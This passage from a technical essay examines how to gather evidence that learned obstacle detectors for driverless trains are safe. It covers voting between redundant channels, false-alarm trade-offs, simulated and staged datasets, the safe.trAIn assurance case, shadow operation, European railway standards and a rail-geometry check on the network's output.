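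That conclusion doesn't follow, because two channels could rely on different parts of a picture and still both miss a grey rock at dusk. Related marks may even be a good sign, since two channels that correctly detect a rock should both use the pixels that show it. A more direct test would count how often both channels miss the same obstacle, but at a 4% miss rate it would need thousands of obstacles to find more than a few joint misses.

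Bad weather can also blind every camera at once. The researchers expect at least one channel to detect this, because fog produces a run of identical images without shapes and driving snow looks like random noise. The train would then make an emergency stop. Detection is plausible in thick fog, but images taken in light fog that hides only distant obstacles might look normal.

### What voting to the safe side does to false alarms

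Voting to the safe side multiplies miss rates together but roughly adds false-alarm rates. In the three-module design, a false alarm from any one of the six channels stops the train. If each channel gives a false alarm once in 600 hours, independently of the others, the train stops needlessly about once in 100 hours. To keep needless stops to about once in 600 hours, each channel would have to give a sixth as many false alarms, but making a channel less sensitive to achieve this usually makes it miss more obstacles.

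The analysis gives no false-alarm rate for the design. Its model contains only situations with an obstacle or a degraded image, so a false alarm on a clear track can't occur in it. Most studies of safety monitors instead leave out unsafe situations. Peleska and colleagues, however, list the false-alarm rate among the aims of testing because it affects availability.

Rail can accept this trade more easily than some other fields because a stopped freight train is normally safe, whereas a drone that rejects its only good landing spot has no such option. But if false alarms stopped a train every few hours, its operator would soon raise the thresholds or switch off a channel, and the calculated hazard rate would no longer apply.

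### Detectors that learn from clear track

Because clear track is easy to film, some researchers train detectors on it alone. De Donato (2023), in *Deep Learning for Railway Safety and Maintenance*, built one from two networks. The first outlines the track ahead, and the second learns to compress and redraw images of clear track. The second network should redraw an unfamiliar object badly, so a large difference between the image and its copy suggests an obstacle.

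He trained and tested the detector on videos from a simulator, since few people have access to real recordings, and putting obstacles on a working track is dangerous. On new images of clear track, the copies were almost perfect, with an average similarity of 0.989 out of 1. He then tested the detector on a single simulated video in which the train approaches a car on the track:

- The car enters the picture 424 metres before the collision.
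- It appears inside the outlined track at about 180 metres.
- The detector's map of differences shows it clearly at about 70 metres.
- Earlier in the same video, the map also highlights the shadow of a tree.

The test therefore produced one correct detection, which is too few to judge recall well, and at least one false alarm. De Donato reports neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. He also used this video to design the step that cleans up the outline of the track, so the test wasn't fully independent.

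The overall similarity score did even worse than the map. It was still about 0.99 when the map already showed the car, and it dropped sharply only a few frames before the collision. An engineer who used only clear track to set an alarm threshold on this score could have met almost any false-alarm target and still received the warning too late to brake.

A detection distance of 70 metres is also short. The detector takes about half a second to process an image, so a train that brakes at 1 metre per second squared could stop in time only if it were travelling at about 41 km/h or less. De Donato suggests this might be enough for a faulty train moving slowly to the next station.

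### Pasted, staged and filmed obstacles

*Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks* produced dangerous examples in larger numbers by pasting objects from ordinary photographs into images of tracks. It trained a detector on 26,810 crops from railway images, along with over a million unrelated pictures, and tested it on 7,142 images made this way.

Pasting objects into images takes little work and gives exact labels, because the researchers know where they put each object. But a pasted object can have unnaturally sharp edges or the wrong lighting, and a detector may respond to these flaws instead of the object. Its recall would then be lower for real branches than for pasted ones on the same track.

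*SynRailObs* (2025) presents a dataset of synthetic images for training obstacle detectors, but tests on real objects. Its test footage shows rocks, branches and parcels placed on tracks at a test site in Chengdu, as well as pedestrians. Machines at the site can imitate rain and smog. Using real objects avoids the artefacts of pasting them into images, but the site is only 80 metres long, which a train at 120 km/h covers in 2.4 seconds. The results therefore don't establish recall at the several hundred metres a fast or heavy train needs to stop.

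German researchers filmed actors on the track to make the RailGoerl24 dataset. It contains 12,205 images with 33,555 labelled people, but only 61 scenes, so most of the images are near-duplicates. For safety, the train reversed away from the actors during filming, so they get smaller in every sequence instead of larger, as they would in front of an approaching train. This makes the dataset unsuitable for detectors that use motion, but doesn't affect those that process single images.

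### Results on new railway recordings

Neumaier, Eiselein and colleagues (2025), in *Development of Data-Factory toolchain and perform ML/AI model training*, tested ordinary object detectors, which learn from labelled examples of people, trains and bicycles. The work is part of Europe's Rail, the European Union's railway research programme. They took a network trained on everyday photographs and trained one copy further on RailGoerl24 and another on OSDaR23, a set of railway recordings from Hamburg. On held-out scenes from the same two datasets, the extra training improved a strict accuracy score by about 180%.

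In March 2026 they added a test on newly recorded data from Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company. The table gives average precision, a score that combines misses and false detections. A detector scores 1 if it finds every object without false detections and 0 if it finds nothing.

| Training | People | Trains | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs only | 0.345 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
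| Also OSDaR23 | 0.281 | 0.027 | – |
| Also RailGoerl24 | 0.356 | – | 0.000 |

Most of the improvement disappeared on the new recordings. The trains in them were far away, in the dark, and looked different from those in Hamburg, so even the network that had learned from railway data found hardly any. The bicycle scores tell us little because the new data contained only two bicycles.

After training on OSDaR23, the network gave noticeably fewer false detections of people in the background than the original network, but it missed many people, and its overall score for detecting them fell. Someone who tested both networks only on clear track would therefore have preferred the worse one. Neumaier and colleagues point out that a lower threshold would recover some of the missed people but produce more false detections.

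The network trained on RailGoerl24 found at most about 70% of the people in the new recordings. If each of the six channels in the freight-train design missed 30% of obstacles, the hazard rate would be about 600 times the limit, even if the channels' misses were fully independent. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the network worked from single images and some of the people were probably small or partly hidden. Neumaier and colleagues weren't trying to build a finished detector, and they expect tracking objects over time and adding other sensors to reduce misses. Still, a miss rate of 4% per channel is an assumption that someone has to verify on the railway in question.

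They conclude that data on rare and hazardous situations remain scarce, and that heavy rain, dense fog and low sun are poorly covered. Data for the detectors are therefore scarcest in conditions where a camera is most likely to fail.

### The safe.trAIn assurance case

The German research project safe.trAIn tried to write an assurance case for a learned obstacle detector on a driverless regional train. Zeller and Schnitzer, both engineers at Siemens, describe the results in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (2025).

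Their method starts from a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", which are properties of learned systems that could make them unsafe. Examples are wrong labels in the training data and poor performance after small changes to the input. The team deals with each concern in three stages:

1. They break it down into goals for this particular train. "Lack of robustness", for instance, becomes a set of goals about conditions such as fog and heavy rain.
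2. They turn each goal into a requirement that someone can check, if possible with a numerical threshold.
3. They assign a test, a review or some other source of evidence to the stage of development where the concern arises, and collect the results in the assurance case.

The second stage is the hardest. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that it may be unclear how a concern affects the safety of the whole train, so experts have to choose the threshold by judgement. A detector could then pass every requirement without anyone having shown that it meets a limit such as 10⁻⁷ per hour. They also say that lists of concerns like theirs are not presented as complete.

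For many of the concerns, the team found suitable methods. Training curves can reveal whether a network has merely memorised its examples, and reviews can show that engineers documented their choices. But the project couldn't show that it had dealt with four others:

- **The gap between synthetic and real data.** Researchers have ways to measure the gap, and the project produced a theoretical argument for handling it. Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that shows the problem to be sufficiently solved.
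- **Unreliability in rare situations.** The team would need a way to find the rare situations in which the train may operate, and then to show that the detector works in them. In service, the train would also need a monitor that reliably detects situations missing from the training data.
- **Uncertainty.** The train would need a reliable way to monitor the detector's uncertainty during operation. The project did not work on this.
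- **Data drift.** A monitor would have to notice in real time when conditions change or the detector gets worse. Methods exist, but the project had not yet applied them to its train.

Each of the last three requirements needs another monitor, which would need its own evidence of recall. The requirement to detect unfamiliar situations reliably is especially hard to meet because, as discussed earlier, no method can do this without assumptions about those situations. Zeller and Schnitzer leave suitable methods to future work.

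They also dismiss the concern that the meaning of "obstacle" might change, arguing that humans won't evolve during the lifetime of a train. That is true, but trains stay in service for decades, and by then people may leave objects that no current dataset contains on level crossings.

Zeller and Schnitzer are unusually open about what is missing, which makes their paper more useful than an assurance case that looked complete. An operator could use the paper to decide what evidence to pay for, and would spend most of the money on situations that rarely arise in ordinary operation.

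### What shadow operation can establish

One source of evidence in safe.trAIn is shadow operation on normal trains, with a driver in charge. Zeller and Schnitzer list it, along with dedicated test tracks, as a way to find problems with the data the detector receives in service. It suits this purpose because a vibrating camera or a dirty lens will show up within weeks.

Suppose a detector runs in shadow operation for 10,000 hours on clear track and never reports an obstacle. At 95% confidence, it would cause fewer than one needless stop per 3,300 hours, approximately. A detector that was switched off would produce the same record, so these hours provide no evidence about recall.

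If the driver notes ten real obstacles during shadow operation and the detector catches all ten, its recall is probably at least 74%. How well shadow operation measures misses therefore depends on the number of obstacles, not the number of hours. Showing directly that missed obstacles occur less than once in 10 million hours would take 30 million hours without a miss. A fleet of 100 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would need 60 years, and someone would have to notice every obstacle the detector missed.

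A human driver is a natural but imperfect reference for judging an obstacle detector. Walter and Hegemann (2024), in *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance*, discuss this problem for a Deutsche Bahn robot that photographs the underside of high-speed trains. The planned detector may learn only from images of undamaged parts, because collecting enough images of defects would not be feasible. Deutsche Bahn plans to have the robot and a maintenance worker inspect the same trains for a set period, then compare how many defects each misses.

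The comparison follows a principle in the European standard EN 50126-2, that a new system should be at least as safe as the one it replaces. This gives a target for recall without requiring perfection, but the target is hard to apply because nobody knows exactly how many defects workers miss. If the worker and the robot both miss a crack, the comparison won't reveal the crack unless someone else inspects the part.

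Walter and Hegemann also ask whether defects that only the robot finds can make up for defects it misses. The robot might overlook a cracked brake part but find a loose cover that the worker missed. A count of defects would weigh the two equally, although the crack is far more dangerous. They mention the option of allowing such offsets only between functions with the same safety integrity level, but leave the question to future research.

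### What the railway standards leave out

Three European standards govern most of the safety evidence for railway systems, but none explains how to show that a learned function is safe.

| Standard | What it asks for | Learned functions |
|---|---|---|
| EN 50126 | A controlled process for specifying and demonstrating safety over a system's life | Doesn't cover how engineers develop or assure them |
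| EN 50129 | A safety demonstration that deals with all identified random and systematic errors | Accepts redundancy as an argument only against random hardware faults |
| EN 50716 | Software whose parts each match a detailed specification (replaces EN 50128) | Describes the difficulties in general terms in an annex |

The entry for EN 50129 matters most for the six-channel design. Duplicating hardware works well because two identical circuits seldom fail by chance at the same moment, but a network that was never trained on fallen trees will miss them every time, and so will its copy. Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that the European standards alone therefore can't support their detector, so they turn to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that allows for remaining errors from machine learning. However, it sets no numerical limits, and the European standards don't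 yet cover trains without drivers, so the figure of 10⁻⁷ per hour comes from research projects.

Under EU Regulation 402/2013, a company can justify a change to the railway by following an accepted code of practice, by comparing it with a similar system already in use, or by estimating the risk explicitly. Walter and Hegemann found no adequate code and no comparable system for the inspection robot, which left only explicit risk estimation, the method that depends most on knowing the miss rate.

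Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, presented a way around the problem on behalf of the International Union of Railways. A network is used to find a stretch of clear track rather than obstacles. A conventional program then checks the result against a second camera. It looks for two visible rails in the proposed place, 1,435 millimetres apart and with a plausible curve and slope, and calculates how far they extend. If the check fails, the clear distance is set to zero and the train stops.

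This is run-time assurance, as with the taxiing aircraft, but here the checking program has to approve every movement. The program should reject the network's mistakes, so the usual result of a mistake is a needless stop. Because the network's errors should affect only availability, images of clear track are the right evidence for evaluating it. Henon's team trained a small network on 650 images from a train simulation game and reached about 90% accuracy. That would be far too low for a detector that had to find obstacles itself, but it is tolerable in a demonstration where errors lead to stops.

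The claim about missed obstacles now depends on the checking program. Henon argues that only a clear track can look like two parallel lines at exactly that spacing. But a low object between the rails might hide neither of them, and a branch could hang at cab height while the rails below remain visible. Engineers would still have to test the program with obstacles like these, but they could choose the obstacles by working through the geometry, which is much easier than guessing what a neural network has failed to learn.
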